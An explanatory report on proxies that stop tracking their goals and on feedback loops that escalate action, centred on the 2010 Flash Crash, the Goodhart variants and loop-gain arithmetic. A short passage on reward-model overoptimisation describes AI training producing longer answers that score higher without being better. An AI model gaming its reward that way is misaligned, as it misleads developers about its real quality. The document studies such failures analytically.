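# When automated systems act on a measurement that has stopped meaning what it should

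## What is a proxy, and how can a system escalate on a bad one?

Automated systems act on measurements. A heating controller switches a heater according to a temperature, a trading program can set how fast it trades by the volume of recent trades, and a company that trains an AI model may adjust it according to a score. In most such cases the designers care about something that no instrument can measure directly, such as comfort or a helpful answer, so they use a quantity that usually moves with it. This works as long as the two keep moving together. When they stop doing so, some systems do their job a little worse, while others act more and more strongly on a reading that no longer reflects what the designers care about. Economists, engineers and AI researchers have each studied parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

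### A thermostat in a draught

A room has an electric heater and a thermostat set to 20°C. The *target*, which is what the system's designers care about, is for the people in the room to be warm. The thermostat measures only the air temperature at one spot on the wall. That temperature is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The number that reaches the switch at a given moment, say 18°C, is the *signal*. The switch turns the heater on below 20°C and off at 20°C or above. Heating is the *action*. Because it warms the sensor, it creates a *feedback loop*, in which an action changes the signal that decides the next action. The loop normally corrects itself, since heating raises the reading until the switch turns the heater off.

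Now suppose the sensor hangs in a cold draught from a gap in the window frame, so the wall temperature no longer tracks the comfort of the room. This is a *proxy failure*, in which the link between proxy and target weakens, breaks or reverses. A weak draught might keep the sensor four degrees below the rest of the room. The heater then stops when the sensor shows 20 and the room is at 24. The occupants are too hot and pay too much for electricity, but the error stays at four degrees. A strong draught might hold the sensor at 12 whatever the heater does, so the reading never reaches 20 and the heater never stops.

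The second outcome is *escalation*, in which the system's action grows or repeats because of what the failed signal shows. A plain on-off heater repeats its action, while a heater that adds power for every minute the reading stays low increases it. The error escalates if the action can no longer bring the signal to the point at which the rule ends the action, and stays steady if it can. The size of the initial error is a poor guide to which will happen. A sensor stuck at 19, one degree short of the setting, will keep the heater running forever, while one that reads four degrees low but still responds to heat will let it switch off.

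Many proxies fail steadily, without any runaway action by the system that uses them, and the failure can still be serious. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models one example, the scores that scientific conferences give to submitted papers as a proxy for scientific worth. Reviewers can establish worth properly only by checking the papers. When papers arrive faster than reviewers can check them, more of the scores rest on superficial signs, such as small benchmark gains or an appearance of technical depth. In the model, the correlation between score and worth then falls and authors gain more from polishing those signs, even while current decisions still look reliable. The model is stylised and does not measure any actual conference.

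### Three routes to escalation

A system can arrive at escalation by at least three routes. The grouping is this report's own, and real incidents often combine them.

Sometimes a system's action moves the signal in the direction that calls for more action. If the heater has a fan that pulls cold air through the window gap and across the sensor, the sensor gets colder as the heater runs harder. The selling program at the centre of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 had a similar loop, since it paced its sales by a trading volume that included those sales. Machine-learning researchers use the word *performativity* for a system that changes the data on which it then learns or acts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the standard example, a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users do over time. Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much one unit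 of action adds to the next round's action, which engineers call the loop gain.

The strong draught illustrates another route to escalation, in which the signal is stuck and the action has no effect on it. The rule has a sound stopping condition, but the signal cannot meet it, so the system continues as if it had not yet done enough. A cut wire or a frozen display could have the same result if the stuck value is on the side that calls for action. A sensor stuck at 25 would leave the heater off and the room cold, which is a failure but not an escalation.

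Many systems can also act on the same signal at once. Imagine forty flats whose heaters all follow one sensor in a draughty stairwell. Every heater comes on, the residents get too hot and open their windows, and cold air reaches the stairwell and lowers the reading further. If each heater adds power as the reading falls, all forty now do so at once. One flat alone would barely have changed the stairwell's temperature, and an engineer who tested only one heater would find nothing wrong with it.

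### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about failing proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation increasingly based policy on the money supply, which they had some hope of controlling. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had until then tracked national income in money terms, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 might have weakened them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst in exactly the measures the banks had chosen.

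Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". By his own account, this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He attributes the collapse to incentives. Once an authority begins to control people by a number, they have a reason to adjust their behaviour to it, and the authority has a reason to ignore this so that it can claim success.

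The version that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an essay by Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is the number that people aim at, as in the "monetary targets" of central banks. In this report, that number is the proxy, and the target remains the thing that the number was supposed to stand for.

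The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) puts him before Goodhart and treats the two as independent. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his illustrations was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where superiors judged departments by this rate, officers could improve it by not recording complaints they had not solved, which would corrupt only the statistic. They could also arrange a lighter sentence for a burglar who confessed to a string of old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so that the courts handed out the wrong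 sentences as well.

Both laws were originally about people who know about the measure and respond to it. Nobody in the draughty room is gaming the thermostat, so neither law quite covers this case.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, widened the idea to cover such cases. They define a Goodhart effect as any case in which optimisation, the push for a better score, causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above a cut-off on M. They describe four variants of the effect, which often occur together.

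*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, then whatever has a very high M probably has both a high G and a positive error. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get players who are worse than the coach expected from their height. When merit and error both follow a bell curve, are independent and vary equally, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is, on average, 10 points above it in real merit. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but the shortfall is predictable and normally steady, and one can correct for it.

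*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an exception. It uses the same model, in which the metric is the sum of the goal and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. The harm is slight if the errors follow a bell curve. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, and the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the top scores. A program that responded to poor results by raising its cut-off could then make things worse with every round.

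*Extremal* failure happens when a system pursuing a better score moves outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. The failure can also happen when someone fits a simple formula to ordinary conditions and leaves out a term that matters only in extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* says this variant is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up, and data from the ordinary range may not reveal the change. Extremal failure can cause escalation. For example, a test rig might be set to speed up a fan until a gauge shows 40 metres per second. If the gauge works normally up to 35 but cannot show more, the rig will keep speeding up the fan even after the wind passes 40.

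In *causal* failure, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A planner who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind and make the map wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without uncertainty or a mistaken theory, since the map was right until the planner acted on it. A teacher who raises a pupil's grade by altering the record has also intervened on the metric, and the pupil has learned nothing. The same thing can happen with a reward model, which developers train to predict human approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that if good answers tend to be long because they are informative, selecting for a high score may produce longer answers that are no better.

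Whether a causal failure escalates depends on which way the action moves the reading and on the rule the system follows. The teacher's altered grade makes the record look satisfactory, so a school that gives extra lessons only below a pass mark will stop giving them. This failure is silent and arguably worse for the pupil, but it doesn't escalate. A rule to keep raising the score has no such stopping point, so a system following it will keep lengthening its answers. Even a rule with a sensible stopping point leads to escalation if the action pushes the reading further from that point, as with the heater and its fan.

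*Adversarial* failure requires another party with its own aims. In the standard example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, which left the country with more of them than before. (Manheim and Garrabrant also say "supposedly", and the story is best taken as a parable.) The problem easily escalates if officials read a growing pile of dead snakes as evidence of a growing plague and raise the reward. In the heated room, a lodger who likes it hot can lay a bag of ice on the sensor. An adversary can exploit any of the three routes, because he only needs to keep the signal in the state that triggers the action.

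*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair as history, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original formulations, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how a given machine will go wrong. A more practical gap is that their cases with several actors depend on the actors having different goals. The forty heaters in the stairwell cause trouble because they all have the same setting and purpose.

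### A fixed rule is enough

Some of these failures involve cheating, but the automated system itself need not cheat, learn or want anything. The thermostat in the strong draught follows its one rule exactly, and a more reliable switch and a more powerful heater would only make the room hotter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly concludes from its mathematics that the severe form of the law, in which a better score goes with a worse outcome, may apply to nearly any algorithm that operates in a complex environment and modifies it, "even without machine learning". That conclusion is tentative because it extrapolates from a very simple model, but the thermostat is enough to prove the narrower claim that a fixed rule can escalate.

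Learning makes the weak point harder to find. Maier and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI models, nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to work against the developers' intent, because nobody can mathematically describe the gap between that intent and what the model has learned. A thermostat, by contrast, can be tested by running the heater for an hour and checking whether the reading rises.

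## What happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the main US share indices, already down for the day, fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes and then rose again almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before it recovered to close 348 points down. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated and published a joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, at the end of September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) printed an edited summary. The staffs traced the start of the fall to one automated program that set its selling rate according to trading volume. Economists, the exchange and the presumed seller have all questioned parts of that account.

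### An order for 75,000 contracts

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes it as the US share-index product with the highest dollar volume. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to hedge against a fall in prices, because a gain on the futures would then offset the loss on the shares.

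Worries about Greek debt had unsettled the markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The quantity of orders waiting near the current price is called *market depth*. It is one sign of *liquidity*, which is how easily someone can trade a large amount of an asset quickly without moving its price.

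At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The staffs did not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company could have given the order to an intermediary, entered the orders by hand, or used a program that took price, time or volume into account. It chose a program based only on volume, set to sell 9% of whatever the market had traded over the previous minute (its *participation rate*), regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program's target would be 900 a minute, and if 50,000 were traded, it would be 4,500.

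The seller presumably cared about how much it could sell without pushing the price down. Its program used trading volume as a proxy for this, and took the previous minute's volume as its signal. It would stop once it had sold all 75,000 contracts, but a falling price would not slow it.

In the previous twelve months, traders had run only two single-day selling programs of that size or larger in the E-mini, one of them by the same company. That time, the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, or fewer than 250 a minute. On 6 May it sold the same number in 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 a minute.

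### From 2:32 to 2:45

According to the staffs' account in MarketWatch, the first sales were to high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs. *High-frequency traders* are firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold positions only briefly. Arbitrageurs buy in one market and sell the equivalent in another where it costs slightly more. They bought E-minis and sold either individual shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, so the selling pressure spread from futures to the share market.

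The high-frequency traders built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts, and as a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce the position. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the market's volume, mostly by buying and reselling. The selling program responded to the higher volume by sending its orders faster, although the staffs said long-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

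By then, few buyers who meant to hold the contracts were left. The high-frequency traders bought from each other and resold to each other within moments, which the staffs compared to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, to the day's low of 1,056. Buy-side depth fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of its level that morning. At 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, while the program still had about 40,000 to sell.

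### Five seconds without trading

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange's system checks for chains of waiting orders that would move the price outside a set range (six index points either way for the E-mini) because there are too few orders on the other side. If it finds one, it pauses all trading. Traders can still enter, change or withdraw orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes. The safeguard therefore depended on price and depth, which the selling program's rule did not use.

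During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came in. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop. The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, though one recovery is not enough to show whether pauses work in general.

The program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose fast. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes up to the pause, roughly 2,700 a minute, so it must have sold the remaining 40,000 or so in about six minutes, at roughly 6,700 a minute. It therefore sold fastest during the recovery, as one would expect of a rule that responded only to volume. This makes it hard to argue simply that the program's speed pushed the price down, since the price rose while the program was selling fastest, after buyers had returned.

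### The collapse in individual shares

A separate crisis hit individual shares from about 2:45, as the E-mini was starting to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and their own risks. After checking, some firms offered worse prices, some offered to trade less, and a significant number left the market altogether. A few went back to trading by hand but had to limit themselves to a handful of securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

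Each firm's pause was prudent on its own, but when many firms paused in response to the same price fall, they removed the buyers they all relied on. This resembles the case of the forty heaters, except that here the shared action was to stop trading.

Orders to sell at whatever price was available then ran into *stub quotes*. Market makers, the firms that undertake to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, could meet that duty with prices so far from the market that they never expected anyone to accept them. With nothing better on offer, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Over 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes, however, stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. Stub quotes are themselves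 a proxy failure, because they satisfied the quoting duty without serving its purpose of ensuring that somebody is always ready to trade.

### Why volume usually tracks liquidity, and why it did not here

A large seller cannot directly see how much the market will absorb, so trading volume is a natural substitute. Every trade needs a buyer, so a busy market usually has many buyers, and an order of a given size is a smaller share of trading. A program that sells a set percentage of volume also sells less in quiet periods, when a program on a fixed schedule would keep selling even with few buyers.

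Standard formulas for the effect of a large order on the price contain the same idea. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, describe a common one, the square-root model:

price change = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

An order for a quarter of a day's volume, in a share whose price typically moves 2% a day, would shift the price by 2% × √0.25, or 1%. If volume quadrupled and nothing else changed, the same order would shift the price by only half as much. But the formula also includes volatility, which tends to rise with volume on a frightening day. If volatility doubles while volume quadruples, the order's predicted effect is unchanged. The program used on 6 May adjusted for volume but not for volatility.

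Volume was also misleading because it counts a contract every time it changes hands, whereas liquidity depends on whether anyone is willing to hold it. In normal trading the two usually go together, because intermediaries who buy a contract soon find someone who wants to keep it. Late in the fall, they mostly sold to each other. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, and the slower intermediaries never more than 1,500. These firms could generate almost any amount of volume, but together they could not have taken on even a tenth of the 75,000 contracts.

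For a few minutes volume was enormous because nobody wanted to hold the contracts, while the depth it was supposed to indicate was disappearing. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme this was partly an extremal failure, since the market had left the range in which volume is a fair guide to liquidity, and partly a causal one, since the program's own sales added to the volume and gave the high-frequency traders more contracts to trade among themselves. The staffs concluded more mildly that in volatile times high volume is "not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

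### Did the program really speed up the fall?

The staffs' account describes a feedback loop in which the program sold, high-frequency traders resold what they had bought, volume rose, and the program sold faster. Varma (2010) called this "pure speculation" in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, a blog post from the weekend after the report appeared. He wanted to see the effect demonstrated, for example in an agent-based model, which simulates a market from the rules its individual traders follow.

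A program that sells 9% of recent volume will sell faster when volume rises, and the totals before and after the pause are consistent with this half of the loop. The other half, that the program's sales caused the rise in volume, is much less certain. The day was turbulent well before 2:32, and other people were selling heavily for their own reasons. The staffs' summary has no estimate of what the volume would have been without the program, which is needed to calculate the loop gain.

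Some of Varma's other objections are weaker. He reads the report as implying that the trouble started once the program had sold its first 3,300 contracts, which is not an unusually large number. But 3,300 was the number the high-frequency traders were holding, and other buyers had also been taking contracts. He also asks why these traders bought 200 more contracts if they were desperate to pass them on. They need not have been desperate, since a net change of 200 in 27,000 contracts traded is what one would expect from firms that keep buying and selling and keep their net position small. His complaint about timing is stronger. Most of the data for individual shares came at one-minute intervals, which are too long to show whether the buy orders disappeared before or after the price fell.

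### Whether high-frequency traders behaved differently

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked those that had traded a lot over the first three days while holding very little, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They then measured, second by second, how this group's holdings moved with the price, and tested whether the relationship changed during the crash. In the minutes when the price fell, only one of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The group's share of total volume fell from about 34% before 6 May to about 29% that day. The slower intermediaries did change their behaviour, and some did not trade at all that day.

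This makes it hard to blame the fall on high-frequency traders panicking or switching strategy, but their usual trading may still have done harm. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of all aggressive sales, meaning sales to a buy order that was already waiting, but 55% of the last hundred contracts sold this way before the best buying price dropped. They tended to take the last buy orders at a price, and they did much the same on 6 May, when there were far fewer orders to take.

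The paper does not independently confirm the official account, because the staffs drew on an early version of it for their narrative of the E-mini market and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC. But its data are about as complete as market data get, except that they cover only orders that led to a trade.

### A break between markets

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, examines whether a breakdown in arbitrage caused the crash. Normally, someone selling a large quantity of E-minis can in effect also sell to the buyers of SPY and of the underlying shares, because arbitrageurs buy the E-minis and sell SPY or the shares. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market, and the same order becomes far more costly. The paper offers "suggestive evidence" that this happened on 6 May.

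If they are right, volume had a further weakness as a proxy, because much of the E-mini's usual liquidity came from other markets and a count of E-mini trades would not show that this link had broken. The evidence is mixed. Trading firms told the regulators that they were still buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares in the worst minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of the excess selling went to a group of traders who were probably doing that. Arbitrage evidently continued in some form over the 13 minutes, but it may have failed in the seconds when it mattered most. The staffs thought arbitrageurs were by then unable or unwilling to supply enough buying.

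### Too large a fall for the size of the order

Kyle and Obizhaeva think the order would have moved the market by far more than 0.03%, the figure implied by many economists' assumption that selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by about 1%. They argue that this assumption ignores how much faster the index market runs than the market for a single share. They measure time by market events, and by their measure the index market runs about 225 times faster than the market for a less liquid share, so selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is comparable to selling 5% of such a share's daily volume on 225 days in a row. They calibrated a formula on some 400,000 orders in individual US shares from 2001 to 2005 and applied it to five crashes that each followed a very large sale.

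| Event | Actual fall | Fall predicted by Kyle and Obizhaeva |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 crash | 25% | 46.43% |
| October 1987 crash | 32% | 16.77% |
| George Soros's sales, October 1987 | 22% | 6.27% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 9.44% | 10.79% |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | 5.12% | 0.61% |

The fall in 2010 was more than eight times larger than predicted, though their summary calls it only "somewhat" larger. It was proportionally the worst fit of the five. The next worst, the Soros episode, was also a sudden plunge that reversed within minutes. The formula leaves out how quickly the seller trades and how fragile the market is at the time, and they suggest that unusually rapid selling may have magnified the temporary effect on price. That would fit the staffs' account, but a fragile market or a failure of arbitrage could explain the gap just as well.

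### The seller, the exchange and the spoofing case

Waddell & Reed denied disrupting the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement in which the company argued that its trades were not large relative to the depth of the market and that the E-mini had rallied while it was selling. According to the regulators' timeline, the E-mini rallied only during the part of the selling after 2:45. The $4.1 billion order was also larger than all the buy orders waiting in the E-mini at 2:30 combined.

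The exchange's owner, CME Group, also rejected the finding that the E-mini had caused the day's events. According to *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it described the 75,000 contracts as genuine hedging by the manager of a $75 billion portfolio. CME Group had an interest in defending its own market. It is probably right that the trades were a hedge, but selling to hedge can still be too fast for the available buyers to absorb.

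There is also a more technical dispute about the kind of orders the program sent. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the seller never submitted "marketable" orders, which trade at once against orders already waiting. If so, the program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, and it is harder to see how it could have driven the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues report this claim but also cite Menkveld and Yueshen's finding that half the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. The two claims contradict each other, and Menkveld and Yueshen had studied the program's trading itself. According to Varma, Nanex also claimed that the published Dow Jones index was running 80 seconds late, in which case ordinary investors may have been watching a fall that had already ended. The staffs did not think delayed data were the main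 cause of the crash.

Nearly five years later, on 21 April 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, including fraud and market manipulation, according to doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*. The charges included *spoofing*, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel so that other traders get a false picture of supply and demand. False sell orders can scare off buyers or persuade others to sell. This is an adversarial failure of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe, but the proxy it distorts is market depth rather than volume, because a cancelled order adds nothing to volume. Spoofing and a volume-driven seller could therefore both have done harm that afternoon. The trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used cannot be used to measure how much spoofing there was, because they leave out orders that never traded.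 Nor do the criminal charges establish how far the price would have fallen without the manipulation.

### What is settled

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010), the day after the report's release, that there was "no one culprit", and little in the later research contradicts him. The critics mostly don't dispute the basic facts. A program using a rule that ignored price began executing a very large sell order in a market that was already short of buyers. Volume then rose sharply while depth almost disappeared, and the program kept selling.

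How much of the fall the program caused is still unresolved. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, about 35,000 of them through the program. Long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program's sales, there would have been enough of these buyers for the remaining 45,000 or so contracts. This comparison is rough, because lower prices probably attracted some of the buyers, but it suggests that the program's selling mattered a good deal.

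It is harder to say how much the program's acceleration mattered. A program that sold the same 75,000 contracts at an even pace over the same 20 minutes would have sold nearly 49,000 of them by 2:45, which is more than the real one did. The damage before the pause may therefore owe more to the decision to sell without a price or time limit, on a day when volume was already high, than to the program's extra speed. The Flash Crash is strong evidence that a program following a volume rule can keep selling into a market with almost no buyers, but much weaker evidence that the rule's own feedback made the fall much deeper.

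### Bostrom's reading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the prospect of machines far more capable than people, uses the Flash Crash as an early illustration of how automated systems go wrong. Grossi's (2016) review, also titled *Superintelligence*, quotes the passage at length. Bostrom follows the regulators' account, in which the hot-potato trading drove up volume, and the selling program treated this as a sign of high liquidity and sold faster. At the worst point, the market had lost a trillion dollars in value. In Grossi's paraphrase, the lesson is that an instruction can be sensible 99.9% of the time and catastrophic in the rare case where its founding assumption no longer holds. A person in such a case can see that the result is absurd and stop, but the program had no instruction to do so.

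Bostrom's retelling is more certain about the loop than the evidence allows. He also says that high-frequency traders withdrew from the market as prices fell, but Kirilenko and colleagues later found that the traders' pattern of trading had not changed. Neither correction affects the lesson, which depends only on the program having continued to act on an assumption that had failed. Bostrom's description of volume "being interpreted by the sell algorithm as an indicator of high liquidity" is also misleading, because the algorithm only multiplied a count of trades by 0.09. The people who chose the rule assumed that volume meant liquidity, and they had given the program neither a price nor a measure of depth that could have shown the assumption to be false.

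## When does a bad signal make the action grow?

Investigators of the Flash Crash described a loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume sped up the selling. Such a loop can have little effect. Depending on its strength, the selling may fade, settle at a higher level or keep growing, and simple arithmetic is enough to find the boundaries between these outcomes.

### A two-line model

Suppose a system works in rounds. In each round it acts in proportion to a signal, and the action feeds into the next reading:

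action = k × signal

next signal = u + b × action

Here k is the strength of the system's response, u is the part of the signal that comes from outside, and b is the amount that one unit of action adds to the next reading. Putting the first line into the second gives

next signal = u + kb × signal

The product kb is the loop gain. If u is 100 and the gain is 0.5, a first reading of 100 is followed by readings of 150, 175 and 187.5. Each increase is half the one before, and the readings approach 200. For any gain between zero and one, the readings approach u × (1 + kb + (kb)² + …), which equals u/(1 − kb). The factor 1/(1 − kb) is the *multiplier*, the ratio of the final signal to what it would have been without the loop.

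When the gain is exactly one, every round adds another 100, so the readings never level off. Above one, each increase is larger than the last, so the signal and the action grow exponentially.

| Loop gain | Multiplier | Rounds to cover 90% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |

When the gain is close to one, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in predicting the outcome. A loop with a gain of 0.99 also looks much like one with a gain of 1.01 for the first few dozen rounds, but only the loop with the lower gain will ever stop growing.

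The gain can also be negative, as in a working thermostat. With a gain of −0.5, the readings go 100, 50, 75, 62.5 and approach about 67. If the gain is below −1, the readings swing further each time.

### Two booksellers

In 2011 a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he watched the page for the next week and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

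The gain for a full round is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. Early in the week Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate would bring it to about $23.7 million, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He thinks bordeebook probably had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer at a price that would cover buying the book from someone else. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped. The gain depended on both rules together, so neither seller could have found it by testing its own program alone.

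Both programs used the rival's price as a proxy for what a new copy could sell for. Once each was following the other, neither price contained any information about buyers, which means u was zero in the model. If bordeebook's program had averaged its usual figure with a fixed $50, the gain would have halved to about 0.63 and its price would have settled near $68.

On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. But Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had risen again to $237.19 on 23 April. The climb had clearly resumed, although one seller may have changed a setting, because that figure does not fit the old factors exactly. Someone had corrected the price but left in place a rule with a gain above one. With the original factors, the price would have taken about 51 daily rounds to rise from $134.97 back to its peak.

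### A seller at 9% of volume

The selling program of 6 May 2010 fits the same model. Its signal was the previous minute's volume, and k was its participation rate of 0.09. If each contract it sold added just one contract to the volume, b was 1 and the gain was 0.09. The multiplier is then 1/0.91, so the program's feedback on itself would have raised volume by about 10%. When b is 1, a seller cannot cause a runaway on its own at any participation rate below 100%.

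If each contract the program sells causes h further trades, for example because a high-frequency trader buys the contract and resells it, the gain becomes 0.09 × (1 + h). This reaches one when h is about 10, meaning that each contract sold leads to about ten more trades that would not otherwise have happened.

A rough upper estimate comes from the last 14 seconds before the pause, when high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of volume, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If the program caused all of that trading and made up 9% of volume itself, the gain was 0.09 + 0.49, or 0.58. The multiplier, which is the ratio of volume with the program to volume without it, is then about 2.4. This estimate is only illustrative.

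The estimate also depends on how the staffs counted, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If the 49% is the group's share of all purchases and sales together, its members' "hot potato" trades with each other made up at most 49% of the total, and the gain from them is at most 0.58. If the staffs added the group's purchases to its sales and divided by a total that counts each trade once, those trades made up at most about 25%, which limits the gain to about 0.34 and the multiplier to 1.5. Including the group's trades with outsiders could raise the gain much further, even close to one, because its members might have been on one side of nearly every trade. But those trades also needed an outsider who had decided to buy or sell, so it is very unlikely that the program caused all of them.

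The true gain was probably well below 0.58. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders had about a third of the volume on ordinary days too, so much of their trading would have happened anyway. If we instead attribute high-frequency trades to the program only in proportion to its share of everyone else's trading, h is 0.49/0.51, or 0.96, the gain is 0.18, and the program raises volume by about a fifth. In addition, the program based its speed on a full minute of volume, so trading in the last 14 seconds before the pause had little time to affect that speed.

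This loop probably amplified the selling without causing runaway growth. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, a blog post by Donald Marron, goes further and sums up the official account as positive feedback that "spawned the short-lived crash". But feedback is positive whenever its gain is above zero, even if it adds 10% and stops.

The harm also depended on a collapse in market depth, which the program's signal did not measure. *Crashes and high frequency trading*, Sornette and von der Becke's 2011 review for the British government's Foresight project, describes volume as roughly liquidity multiplied by velocity, the speed at which contracts change hands. If liquidity falls to a fortieth of its earlier level while velocity rises a hundredfold, volume rises to two and a half times its earlier level. On 6 May, waiting buy orders shrank by more than 97% in about a quarter of an hour. A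 program selling 9% of volume would have become far too large for that market even if its sales had not raised the volume it was responding to.

Besides the feedback through volume, falling prices made other people sell. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette tried to measure the feedback in the market as a whole. They fitted a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, to rapid price changes in the E-mini from 1998 to 2010. The model's *branching ratio* is the average number of events an event directly triggers, and it corresponds to the loop gain. At a ratio of 0.5, the market has twice as many price changes as outside causes alone would produce. They found that the ratio rose strikingly over the period and that growth in trading activity did not explain the rise.

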